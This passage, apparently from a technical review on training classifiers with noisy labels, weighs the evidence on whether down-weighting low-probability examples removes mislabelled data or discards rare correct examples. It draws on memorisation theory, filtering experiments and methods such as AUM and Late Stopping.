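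In practice, the three percentages would change with the noise rate. A network trained on data with 40% wrong labels usually learns less, so it gives more correctly labelled examples a low p. In the tests by Seedat and colleagues, the difficulty scores became much less reliable as the share of altered examples grew. This offsets some of the effect of the higher base rate of wrong labels, so the rise from 41% to 90% is probably larger than it would be in a real dataset.

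### Photographs that many classifiers get wrong

Measuring θ on real data requires finding the wrong labels by hand. Annotators have relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images twice, and Guo used these relabellings to check how often an image's original label is wrong when classifiers fail to predict it. In the more recent relabelling, annotators drew a box around each noticeable object. Guo counts the original label as wrong if none of the boxed objects belongs to the labelled class.

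| Group of validation images | Share of all images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| One standard network predicts another class | about 25% | 28% |
| All 66 networks predict another class | 3.8% | 61% |
| Lowest average p across the 66 networks | 3.8% | 58% |

The third premise is thus false for images that a single network gets wrong, but true for the small group that all 66 networks get wrong. By the formula above, this small group contains only about a fifth of all the wrong labels, while the images that a single network gets wrong contain roughly 60%. A strict method can select a low-p group in which most labels are wrong, but most of the wrong labels then stay outside the group and continue to influence training.

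In the strictest group, 61% of the images have a wrong label. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a network may have named one of the others. Only 11% are correctly labelled images of a single object that no network recognised. With the older relabelling, the share of wrong labels in this group rises to 69%. The two relabellings differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of all images, so even careful checking leaves some uncertainty about θ.

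Examples with low predicted probability can often be mislabelled even when a dataset has few wrong labels. In the CIFAR-10 test set, only 0.8% of labels differ from the most common human answer. Yet when every classifier in one of the strictest combinations disagreed with an image's label, the label was wrong about half the time (for example, in 7 of 13 images). These classifiers were so accurate that they rarely all disagreed with a correct label.

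A set of examples with low predicted probability can also have mostly correct labels. ImageNet-A consists of clear photographs of single objects, which people selected from images that a standard network had misclassified. An annotator who checked a sample for Guo found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images whose labels could be judged, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole.

Examples with low p also tend to be ambiguous. VQA v2 is a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions, but for 66% of the questions on which all six tested models failed to give it. Many of these disputed answers may be reasonable.

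Down-weighting relies on a network's predictions for its own training examples, whereas the ImageNet networks in these measurements had learned from a separate training set and could not have memorised the labels that Guo checked. Their training labels were also fairly good. Larson and Leach tested classifiers that had learned from the same kind of errors they were supposed to find, and flagged every page whose predicted category differed from its label. Only between 38% and 53% of the flagged pages had a wrong label, partly because many errors in this collection follow a pattern. Of the pages labelled "letter" that received a new label, 84% were memos, and a network that has learned to call such memos letters does not flag them, which makes c small in the formula.

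### An experiment with known hard examples

None of these studies could say how many of the hard correct examples a cut-off removes, because nobody knew in advance which examples were hard. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, solved this by making the hard examples themselves. They started with Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes, and gave each class one of five levels of difficulty and one of five levels of noise. Each of the 25 combinations covered eight classes. They built three datasets, with a different source of difficulty in each:

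- **Imbalance.** Each higher level of difficulty halves the number of images in a class. The dataset sizes imply 400 images in each of the easiest classes and 25 in each of the hardest.
- **Diversity.** Every class has the same number of images, but the easiest classes contain only 25 distinct photographs, each with 15 altered copies, such as rotated or mirrored versions. In the hardest classes, all 400 photographs are distinct.
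- **Closeness to the boundary.** An accurate pretrained network indicates how to change the pixels of each image so that its loss rises. Harder classes get larger changes, and only images that the network still assigns to their original class remain in the dataset.

They then replaced labels at random with a probability of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the noise level of the class, and always drew the new label from a class with the same noise level. Overall, 20% of the labels in each dataset were wrong. Average loss rose with both difficulty and noise level.

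Forouzesh and Thiran trained a network on each dataset, used various measurements from this training to remove suspicious examples, and trained a new network on the rest. The test images were balanced across classes and had no added label noise. Each table cell contains the percentage of wrong labels removed, the percentage of the hardest correct examples kept, and the new network's test accuracy.

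| Filter (removed / kept / accuracy, %) | Imbalance | Diversity | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss above the median | 69 / 3 / 25.8 | 73 / 38 / 42.7 | 82 / 46 / 43.3 |
| Given label rarely predicted during training | 88 / 0.3 / 25.3 | 90 / 41 / 44.4 | 99 / 59 / 49.1 |
| Bell curves fitted to the final loss | 10 / 57 / 31.1 | 34 / 66 / 42.9 | 22 / 79 / 44.9 |
| Bell curves fitted to the loss summed over training | 52 / 12 / 30.3 | 63 / 69 / 45.6 | 97 / 70 / 50.7 |
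| Feature distance and training accuracy | 46 / 61 / 34.9 | 43 / 68 / 45.4 | 68 / 77 / 49.8 |

In the imbalanced dataset, the median cut-off on the loss kept 3% of the hardest correct examples, whereas removing half the dataset at random would have kept 50%. The 3% amounts to about two dozen images for forty classes, so many of these classes probably had no correct training images left. In the boundary dataset, the cut-off kept 46%, only slightly fewer than random removal, and it found more of the wrong labels. The share of hard correct examples that a loss cut-off keeps therefore depends on why they are hard, and in this experiment it was by far the lowest for examples that were hard because they were rare.

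A median cut-off discards half the data whatever the noise rate. If 20% of labels are wrong, at most 40% of the discarded examples can be wrong, even if the cut-off catches every error. The actual share was 27% for the imbalance dataset, 29% for the diversity dataset and 32% for the boundary dataset, so most of the discarded labels were correct in all three. The choice of the median explains these low shares as much as the loss does. A cut-off that discarded less data would have kept more correct examples, but also more wrong ones.

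The loss in the first row comes from the end of training, when networks have often memorised many wrong labels. Measuring it earlier would probably have helped to find wrong labels, but not necessarily to keep hard examples. The second filter counts how often the network predicted the given label throughout training. It removed many more wrong labels, but in the imbalanced dataset it kept even fewer of the hardest correct examples.

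The test accuracies also show that removing more wrong labels does not always produce a better network. In the imbalanced dataset, fitting bell curves to the final loss removed only 10% of the wrong labels, yet accuracy was five points higher than with the median cut-off, which removed 69%. The bell-curve filter left 29,100 training images and the median cut-off left only 15,500, so the difference in accuracy may come partly from the amount of data and not only from the hard examples. The comparison also has no result for a network trained on the unfiltered data, so it does not show whether any of the filters improved accuracy.

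### Distance from the centre of the labelled class

The last filter in the table uses a measure that Forouzesh and Thiran call static centroid distance. The final layer of a network computes its scores from features, a list of numbers that describe the image. For each class, they average the features of all images given that label, then measure the straight-line distance between each image's features and the average for its given label. They calculate this distance when the network first gets half of the training labels right, because they found that hard and mislabelled examples differed most around then.

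The idea is that a rare dog still looks like a dog, even if the network does not yet classify it as one. During training, the features of hard examples in a class moved closer together, while the features of cats mislabelled as dogs were too different to join them reliably. The distance between features increased with label noise but not with difficulty. The other measures tested, including the loss, changed in the same way for at least one kind of difficulty as for noise.

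The filter combines distance with the share of epochs in which the network predicted the given label, because distance alone does not separate easy examples from hard ones. It fits three bell-shaped clusters to these two values. The clusters should correspond to easy, hard and mislabelled examples, and the filter removes the one with large distances where the network rarely predicted the given label. It kept most of the hardest correctly labelled examples in all three datasets, but in two of them it also kept more than half of the mislabelled ones.

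The percentages vary between analyses. In the main results, the filter removed 46% of the wrong labels and kept 61% of the hardest correct examples. In a second analysis of the imbalanced dataset, reported in an appendix, the same filter removed 58% and kept 47%. An older filter that combines two other measures kept 73% of the hardest correct examples in the main results and 19% in the appendix.

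The new filter also worked on human labelling errors. On a version of CIFAR-10N with about 9% wrong labels, it removed 10% of the images, and the network trained on the rest reached 89.9% accuracy. The median cut-off on the loss gave 85.5%. That cut-off discards half the images, so at least 82% of those it discarded must have had correct labels. On Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with about 8% wrong labels, the new filter reached 83.1%, but three other filters came within 0.1 percentage points.

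Artificial difficulty differs from real difficulty in several ways. Forouzesh and Thiran gave all images in a class the same level of difficulty, whereas in most datasets hard images are scattered among easy ones. A rare breed within the class "dog" may lie far from the average dog, so the distance measure could mistake it for a labelling error. The experiment also mislabelled easy and hard classes at the same rate, although people make more mistakes on confusing images. In the diversity dataset, the hardest classes are ordinary classes, and the other classes were made easier. The boundary dataset relies on tiny pixel changes that confuse a network, and these may not resemble what makes a husky look like a wolf. Forouzesh and Thiran acknowledge that their three methods do not cover every reason an example may be hard.

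### How far the losses overlap

Recent studies in other settings have measured how much the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples overlap. Cross-entropy loss is minus log p, where p is the predicted probability of the given label, so any overlap in loss is also an overlap in p.

Under uniform noise, wrong labels can separate well from correct ones. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) introduces a loss that makes the model stop learning from examples beyond a certain threshold. With 50% and 80% uniform noise, the losses of correct and wrong labels formed two distinguishable groups, and the gap between them became clearer from epoch 50 to epoch 200. As with generalized cross-entropy, the loss itself helps to keep improbable labels improbable, which would include the correct labels of hard examples beyond the threshold.

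*Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) found much more overlap in photographs of skin lesions with eight possible diagnoses. Li and Wang kept DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, fixed and trained only a small classifier on its features. They measured overlap as the area shared by two distribution curves, so 0% means the curves are completely separate and 100% means they are identical.

| Added noise | Average loss, correct labels | Average loss, wrong labels | Overlap |
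|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 1.36 | 2.23 | 53% |
| 40% uniform | 1.58 | 2.12 | 61% |
| 40% class-dependent | 1.23 | 1.62 | 61% |

If there were equally many correct and wrong labels, the best possible rule based on the loss would misclassify half of the overlap, or between 27% and 31% of the examples. Li and Wang therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that the loss cannot classify more than half of the examples. The loss is informative, but not enough to ensure that the discarded examples are wrongly labelled. When they kept the 39% of images with the lowest loss under 40% uniform noise, 95% of these had correct labels. Their figures imply that 62% of the other images were mislabelled, and only 55% in a similar comparison with class-dependent noise. Since 40% of all labels were wrong, the third premise was true in both cases by a modest margin.

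These percentages include all correct examples, most of which are easy. Hard correct examples should overlap more with mislabelled ones. *Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared mislabelled examples with the correctly labelled examples that had the highest average loss over training. The losses of the two groups were "nearly indistinguishable" at first and only later developed differently. But the hard examples were chosen for their high loss, so some overlap was inevitable.

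Comparing classes avoids this circularity, because an example's class does not depend on its loss. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested co-teaching, which also selects low-loss examples, on skin images with 20% instance-dependent label noise. In the largest class, correct labels tended to have clearly lower losses than wrong ones. In two of the small classes, correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset. Co-teaching discarded all the correct examples of these two classes early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero.

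## What is lost when rare correct examples are ignored

Co-teaching's zero accuracy on two classes of skin image is an extreme case of a harm that any down-weighting method can cause. The fourth premise of the argument is that the harm from ignoring correct low-p examples is smaller than the benefit of ignoring wrong ones. Whether this is true depends on how much a single rare example helps. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) calculates this for a simplified kind of dataset.

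### The value of an example that appears once

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. Members of a subpopulation share a label, and for many subpopulations the learner can't infer that label from the other subpopulations. The frequency of each subpopulation is also unknown.

A training set contains some subpopulations many times, some once and some not at all. If the learner fits the only example of a subpopulation, it will classify the rest of that subpopulation correctly at test time. Otherwise it has to guess. The value of fitting the example is therefore roughly the frequency of its subpopulation, and the only evidence of this frequency is that the subpopulation appeared once.

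A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). Weighting every possible frequency by this probability gives the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here E is the average over all subpopulations. Feldman proves that a learner's expected test error exceeds that of the best possible learner by at least τ₁ for every such single example the learner misclassifies.

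One of Feldman's examples has subpopulations of only two frequencies. For n = 1,000, half of the data come from 500 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 each, and the other half from 500,000 subpopulations at 1 in 1,000,000 each.

| Frequency of the subpopulation | Number of subpopulations | Expected number that appear exactly once | Share of the test data they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 184 | 18.4% |
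| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

About 684 of the 1,000 training examples are thus the only ones from their subpopulation. These 684 subpopulations make up 18.45% of the test data, so τ₁ is 0.1845/684, or about 0.00027. A learner that misclassifies all 684 subpopulations loses about 18 percentage points of test accuracy, and one that guesses between two equally common classes on them loses about 9.

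Nearly all of this gain comes from 184 of the 684 examples, and the other 500 add almost nothing. The learner can't distinguish the two groups because each example appears only once and no other example confirms its label, so it has to fit all 684 to gain the 18 points.

A second example from the same subpopulation removes most of this uncertainty. In the same training set, about 92 of the more common subpopulations appear exactly twice, compared with an average of only 0.25 very rare ones. Two similar examples with the same label are therefore almost certainly worth fitting. The same reasoning applies to the five dogs of the rare breed in the earlier training set, but a rule based on p suppresses them even though the data contain enough information to justify keeping them.

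Feldman also considers a more realistic case, in which the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is 0.47/n. With ten classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

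### Why a wrong label can be worth fitting

Feldman extends the result to datasets in which some labels are wrong. If an example is the only one from its subpopulation, no similar example contradicts its label, so fitting it is best as long as the given label is more likely to be right than any other single label. Not fitting it increases the expected error by τ₁ multiplied by the difference between the probability that the given label is right and the probability of the next most likely label.

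Suppose there are ten classes and an annotator replaces 40% of the labels at random, drawing from all ten classes. Each label is then correct with probability 64%, and each wrong class has probability 4%, so the margin is 0.6. Fitting single examples is still the best policy at this noise rate, although 36% of the fitted labels are wrong. The learner cannot fit only the correct ones, because a useful exception and an error look the same when each appears once.

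This argument doesn't apply to every wrong label. The mislabelled cat described earlier resembles many correctly labelled cats, so a model can learn its true class from them. Feldman says that memorising such a label is unnecessary and can even be harmful. The theory therefore supports fitting isolated examples, including some with wrong labels, but not examples whose labels are contradicted by many similar ones, even though both kinds of example can have the same low p.

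### Which assumptions the result needs

The result depends heavily on subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n. Suppose 50 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 100 replace the 500 in the first row of the table. Each appears about ten times in the training set and almost never exactly once. Nearly all the single examples then come from the one-in-a-million subpopulations, and ignoring them all lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Feldman proves that the loss in accuracy is negligible whenever the frequencies have a wide enough gap around 1/n.

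Feldman cites the long tails of rare categories in datasets with detailed annotations as support. But the subpopulations that matter depend on the features a network uses and may not match any category people would name, so their frequencies are hard to measure directly.

The learner must also be unable to predict the label without the example, which is less likely if the network was pretrained on a large image collection. If a pretrained network already recognises the rare breed as a dog, the breed's only photograph in the new training set adds little.

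Fitting a rare example helps on new inputs only if it also changes the predictions for similar inputs. Feldman points out that one could alter any trained classifier to give wrong answers on exactly its training images with practically no effect on new images, so fitting the training data is not valuable in itself. Feldman shows that fitting an example does change the predictions for similar inputs in nearest-neighbour methods and in some linear classifiers with many input dimensions, and considers this likely for deep networks.

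The simple model also leaves out the possibility that memorising a wrong label harms predictions for other subpopulations. Its subpopulations are separate, so a memorised wrong label affects only its own subpopulation, where the learner would otherwise have had to guess. In a neural network, all examples share parameters, and Yuan and colleagues' estimates of the harm from individual wrong labels suggest that fitting them also worsens predictions for correctly labelled images.

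Finally, the theory compares fitting an example with never fitting it, but a network may still fit a down-weighted example later in training. The harm applies only to examples that remain unfitted at the end, though there can be many of these. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network trained with mean absolute error failed to reproduce about a quarter of the correct labels.

### What happens when memorised examples are removed

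*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on real images. It measured memorisation as how much more often networks predict an example's given label when the example is in the training set than when it is left out. Lim and colleagues later used the same comparison for human label errors. A strongly memorised example will usually have a low p until the network memorises it, so down-weighting would suppress many of these examples.

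Measuring the effect of each example directly would mean retraining the network many times without it, or millions of training runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. For each image, they compared how often the networks trained with it and the networks trained without it predicted its label. They estimated the influence of each training image on each test image in the same way.

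They then removed the memorised images, those with a memorisation score of at least 0.3, and trained again. On ImageNet, these were about 32% of the training images. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images reduced it by about 2.6 points. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though they included outliers and wrong labels. But the difference of 0.8 points is small, and losing nearly a third of the data did not reduce accuracy much in either case.

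In a second, more selective experiment, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class in which the training image raised the probability of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, covering 888 test images. Of these test images, 774 depended this strongly on only one training image.

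The training images in these pairs make up at most 2% of the training set. Removing them lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Nearly all the loss therefore came from test images that resembled the removed examples, as the theory predicts.

These results probably overstate the benefit in practice. The researchers chose which training images to remove based on their effect on this particular test set. Some pairs of training and test images were also near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, an artefact of how the dataset was collected. Almost all pairs with an influence above 0.4 were of this kind, but more than 80% of pairs had a lower influence, and in most of those the images looked alike without coming from the same series.

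The method must miss many useful examples, because most rare training examples have no counterpart in the test set that could reveal their value. A subpopulation that appears once in 50,000 training images would appear on average only 0.2 times in 10,000 test images. Of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images with a memorisation score above 0.25, at most 6% appeared in a high-influence pair. The others may be useful, worthless or wrong, and this experiment can't distinguish between these cases.

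Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on text. In a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, removing the 30% most memorised sentences reduced accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 points for a random 30%. Results on two other language tasks were in the same direction. Positive phrases made up 36% of the phrases in the most memorised negative reviews, compared with 23% in all negative reviews. One of these reviews is correctly labelled negative, but many of its words suggest a positive label because it praises the film's promising opening before condemning the rest.

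Zheng and Jiang measured memorisation with an influence function, which estimates, without retraining the model, how the predicted probability of a label would change if its example had slightly less weight. In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation research, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) warn that such estimates often agree poorly with the results of retraining deep networks. This problem doesn't affect the accuracy losses, which Zheng and Jiang measured by retraining the model after removing the sentences.

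### Rare features in new combinations

A rare example may help a model on inputs outside the example's own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study inputs that combine several features, some common and some very rare. In their linear model, the correct output is the sum of the contributions of the features present.

For example, suppose a training example contains two common features, known to contribute 2 and 3, and one rare feature. If the correct output is 9, the rare feature must contribute 4. A model that fits this example can then use that value when the rare feature appears in any other combination. It can even handle an input with two rare features that never occurred together in training, provided it learned each from its own example. Feldman's calculation doesn't include this benefit.

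The same mechanism spreads errors. If the output in the training example should have been 8, the model's estimate for the rare feature is off by one in every combination. Zhou and colleagues prove that random errors in the training outputs add expected squared error roughly in proportion to the number of such rare features in a test input. They also acknowledge that memorisation can be harmful when rare features are mislabelled.

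They tested the idea with networks that add the values of three images. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each assigned a value from 0 to 9 and shown only once in training. Each test input contained two of these ten characters. The table shows the test loss with and without strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that kept the networks from fitting the training data as closely.

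| How the network combines the three images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately, then adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a small network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes all three from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorisation helped only the networks that processed each image separately. With strong weight decay, their training loss was still at most 0.05, so they fit the training data only slightly worse but did much worse on the new combinations. The test reused the ten character images from the training set, so it doesn't show whether the networks would recognise the same characters in different handwriting. Weight decay also affects all parameters and examples, so a loss function that suppresses only low-p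 examples might have a different effect.

### Who bears the loss

Limiting memorisation harms some groups more than others. Feldman calculates the effect for a learner whose probability of predicting an example's label can rise by at most 50 percentage points from having seen that example. The calculation uses ten classes, and the subpopulation frequencies again follow the 1/i pattern.

| Group | Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from limited memorisation |
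|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Smaller group, equally varied | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Equally large group, more varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If one dataset combines the first two groups, the smaller group already has the higher error rate and also loses more than twice as much from the restriction. Feldman cites experiments that found this kind of unequal effect with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the model, and with compression, which makes a trained network smaller. Neither technique singles out low-p examples, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about down-weighting.

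*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* provides more direct evidence from co-teaching, which was given the noise rate and discarded that share of examples, choosing those with the highest loss. With 20% noise and 7,008 skin images, it discarded about 1,400 images at a time, which could include every image of a small class. The table compares co-teaching with cross-entropy on three image datasets with unequal class sizes and instance-dependent noise. The first figure in each pair is the average over the last epochs, and the second is from the epoch with the best accuracy on noisy validation data.

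| Test accuracy (%), last epochs / chosen epoch | Cross-entropy | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 20% noise | 80.0 / 80.6 | 73.1 / 74.0 |
| Skin lesions, 50% noise | 55.4 / 66.5 | 65.7 / 66.2 |
| Blood cells, 20% noise | 93.3 / 94.5 | 95.8 / 96.0 |
| Blood cells, 50% noise | 63.8 / 75.2 | 86.2 / 88.7 |
| Tissue samples, 20% noise | 82.5 / 88.2 | 87.6 / 90.2 |
| Tissue samples, 50% noise | 55.2 / 70.7 | 71.0 / 75.9 |

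On the skin images with 50% noise, co-teaching's average accuracy in the last epochs was ten points higher than cross-entropy's. The gain came from the largest of the seven classes, and co-teaching did worse than cross-entropy in most of the others. Stopping cross-entropy training at the chosen epoch gave the same average accuracy as co-teaching.

The results on tissue images show that unequal class sizes cause part of the problem. The classes in the original dataset were similar in size, and with 20% label noise, co-teaching beat cross-entropy on every class. When images were removed to make the largest class a hundred times the size of the smallest, co-teaching still had the higher average accuracy but did worse than cross-entropy on the small classes.

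Another method, CDR, improved accuracy in every class of this unbalanced dataset. It restricts how it updates the network parameters that seem less important for fitting correct labels, without discarding any examples. At 20% noise, its average accuracy over the last epochs was 87.1%, almost the same as co-teaching's 87.6%, so a higher average didn't require giving up accuracy in the small classes. At 50% noise, CDR reached only 60.8%, against 71.0% for co-teaching.

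Co-teaching also did badly with human labeling errors. On retinal photographs that community health workers had graded for diabetic eye disease, its accuracy over the last epochs was 38.3%, compared with 46.4% for cross-entropy. It failed completely on the last two of the five grades, presumably the most severe ones. Symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a multiple of absolute error to cross-entropy, reached 56.0% and beat cross-entropy in all but one class.

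Symmetric cross-entropy keeps a substantial gradient weight at low p, so small classes can still recover, whereas co-teaching gives the examples it discards a weight of zero. Absolute error alone and truncated generalized cross-entropy are closer to co-teaching, but the benchmark didn't test them. Symmetric cross-entropy did not always help small classes, however. On a larger collection of retina photographs, it did better on them than co-teaching but worse than cross-entropy.

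### When wrong labels cost more than rare examples are worth

The case for ignoring low-p examples is strongest when many labels are wrong. On the blood cells with 50% noise, co-teaching beat cross-entropy by 22 points in the last epochs and by 13 points at the chosen epoch. Learning a few rare examples would be unlikely to make up that difference. Feldman and Zhang describe memorisation as a result of tuning for "long-tailed and mostly noiseless data", so their removal experiments are weak evidence about datasets in which half the labels are wrong.

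A simple calculation shows what the balance depends on. As before, let θ be the share of low-p examples that are wrongly labelled. Let v be the average gain in test accuracy from fitting a correct one, and h the average loss from fitting a wrong one. If these effects simply add up, ignoring all the low-p examples improves accuracy when:

θh > (1 − θ)v

In the invented datasets from the previous section, 41% of the flagged examples had wrong labels at a noise rate of 5%, and 90% did at a noise rate of 40%. At 5% noise, ignoring the flagged examples helps only if a wrong label does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a correct example does good. At 40% noise, the harm needs to be only one ninth as large as the good.

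Both v and h also differ between datasets. The value of a correct example, v, is high if many subpopulations have a frequency near 1/n and the network can't predict their labels from other data. It is close to zero if the remaining low-p examples are one of a kind. The harm from a wrong label, h, is probably small if the errors are few and isolated, and larger if they resemble one another, because the network can then learn them as a pattern. But such errors may not have a low p.

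The value of v also depends on how the test counts errors. If a method misclassifies every image in one of seven classes, and that class makes up 1% of the test images, accuracy falls by at most one point when all images count equally, but by up to 14 points when all classes do. The fourth premise can therefore be true of a dataset by the first measure and false by the second.

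## Telling hard correct examples from wrong ones by other evidence

The current p alone is not enough to tell a rare dog from a mislabelled cat. But the network's earlier predictions for the two images may have differed, and a person can often see from the photographs which label is wrong.

### The average lead of the given label

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, introduced the area under the margin, or AUM, which Pellegrino and colleagues later used as their second method of finding wrong labels. It is the given label's average lead over T epochs:

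AUM = (1/T) · Σ (score of the given label − highest other score)

The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, so each term equals log(p/r), where r is the highest probability of any other class. This differs slightly from the margin used so far, log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.05, the term is −2.89 if one other class has a probability of 0.90, but only −0.18 if the highest probability of any other class is 0.06. A label therefore gets a lower AUM when the network puts most of the probability on one other class than when it spreads the probability over many classes.

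The method assumes that other examples support a correct label and oppose a wrong one. Training on correctly labelled birds holds down the dog score of a bird labelled "dog", whereas training on other dogs raises the dog score of an uncommon breed, which should eventually become its highest score. Averaging over epochs matters because the two groups overlap at any single epoch. Pleiss and colleagues found that AUM rankings from networks of different designs had a correlation of 98%, compared with 75% for rankings by training loss. *LiLAW* (2025) compares several such measures on CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise. AUM ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one 97% of the time after three epochs and 96% after ten. The figure fell from 92% to 76% for a score that measures only how far the current prediction is from the given label.

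An AUM of zero would be a poor cut-off, because on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues instead find the cut-off by adding labels that are certain to be wrong. With N images and c classes, they move N/(c + 1) random images into an invented extra class. They train until the learning rate first drops, which on CIFAR is halfway through normal training, and set the cut-off at the AUM below which 99% of the moved images fall. Every other image at or below the cut-off counts as mislabelled. A second run moves different images into the extra class, so that the images moved in the first run can also be checked.

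With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images lowered the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained on only the correct labels. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, the method removed 13% of the images and the error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%, whereas removing random images raised it. Pleiss and colleagues infer that the method removes few useful examples. The lower average error supports this, but the error on rare kinds of image could still have risen. They also warn that automated cleaning can create or amplify biases in a dataset.

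AUM assigns its invented labels to random images, so they resemble uniform noise. If 40% of all birds are labelled "dog", the p of these wrong labels moves towards 0.4, but the p of the invented labels reaches only about 0.09 when there are ten real classes. The wrong labels therefore lie well above the cut-off, and the method misses them. With this kind of noise on CIFAR-10, AUM lowered the error from 23.7% to 10.3% when 20% of labels were wrong, but only from 43.7% to 41.3% when 40% were.

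The training loss also affects AUM. Pellegrino and colleagues found that their piecewise-zero loss, which ignores examples below a cut-off, produced the widest AUM gap between correct and wrong labels of all the losses they tested. But it would also ignore hard correct examples below the cut-off, which would then no longer help raise their own AUM. Cross-entropy is therefore probably the better loss for measuring AUM when the goal is to protect such examples.

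### The order in which a network learns the labels

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, rank examples by learning time, defined as the first epoch at which the network has predicted the given label k times in a row. They train a network until it has learned all but a small share of the examples, discard the ones it has not learned, and start again with a new network on the rest. They repeat this until the discarded share matches the noise rate, which the user must know or estimate.

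Most methods for noisy labels stop training early to avoid memorising wrong labels. Late Stopping trains each network for longer, even though this lowers its accuracy on new images, because it uses the network only to rank the examples. The extra training gives the network time to learn hard correct examples, on the assumption that most wrong labels take even longer to learn. The table shows how many of the 5,000 most suspicious images, out of 45,000, had wrong labels when 40% of all labels were wrong.

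| Share of wrong labels among the last 5,000 (%) | Ranked by loss | Ranked by learning time |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 91.5 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent noise | 77.3 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform noise | 84.7 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent noise | 42.6 | 91.8 |

In the last row, the images with the highest loss were hardly more likely to be mislabelled than randomly chosen ones, while those selected by learning time were still mostly mislabelled. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports a pattern that may explain the difference. Networks predicted the given label of hard correct images at some epochs but not others, whereas they persistently predicted a different label for mislabelled images. Entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, could not separate the two groups by itself.

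When Yuan and colleagues used Late Stopping to reduce the noise rate from 40% to 20%, they lost 1.4% of the correct labels on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise and 8.0% (about 2,200 images) on CIFAR-100. They acknowledge that the method loses some images from rare subclasses because it removes examples in large portions to save computing time. The wrong labels that remain are those the network learns early, a problem that Early Cutting later addressed.

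### Loss curves that follow a reference

Qin and colleagues compare the shape of each example's loss curve over the last 25 epochs with that of the average loss curve for a set of images with trusted labels. The example's score is the Pearson correlation between the two curves, which ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on their overall level.

Suppose the reference loss over four epochs is 2.0, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1. A hard correct example has losses of 4.0, 3.7, 3.4 and 3.3, and a mislabelled one has 3.0, 3.4, 3.3 and 3.5. The hard example has the higher average loss, so a loss cut-off would discard it first. But the correlation between its losses and the reference losses is almost 1, while the mislabelled example's correlation is −0.87.

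Qin and colleagues built this score into InfoBatch, which shortens training by skipping some examples in each epoch. They tested it on CIFAR-100N, where people mislabelled 40% of the images, and skipped about half the training. Accuracy was 56.1% when training on everything, 56.0% when InfoBatch chose examples by loss, and 60.7% when it chose them by correlation. With 80% uniform noise, the gain was only 0.4 points. InfoBatch normally skips low-loss examples and keeps high-loss ones, which is a bad policy when many labels are wrong. The comparison shows that the correlation is useful, but not that it beats methods that keep low-loss examples.

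Reducing the reference set from 10,000 images to 10 hardly changed accuracy, except under the heaviest noise. In another test, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 56.2% when 30% of the reference labels were wrong, and to 53.7% when 40% were. Ten images cannot represent a hundred classes, so the reference curve must mainly reflect the general progress of training. Examples from a rare class that the network learns late, after the reference curve has flattened, may correlate poorly with that curve even if their labels are right.

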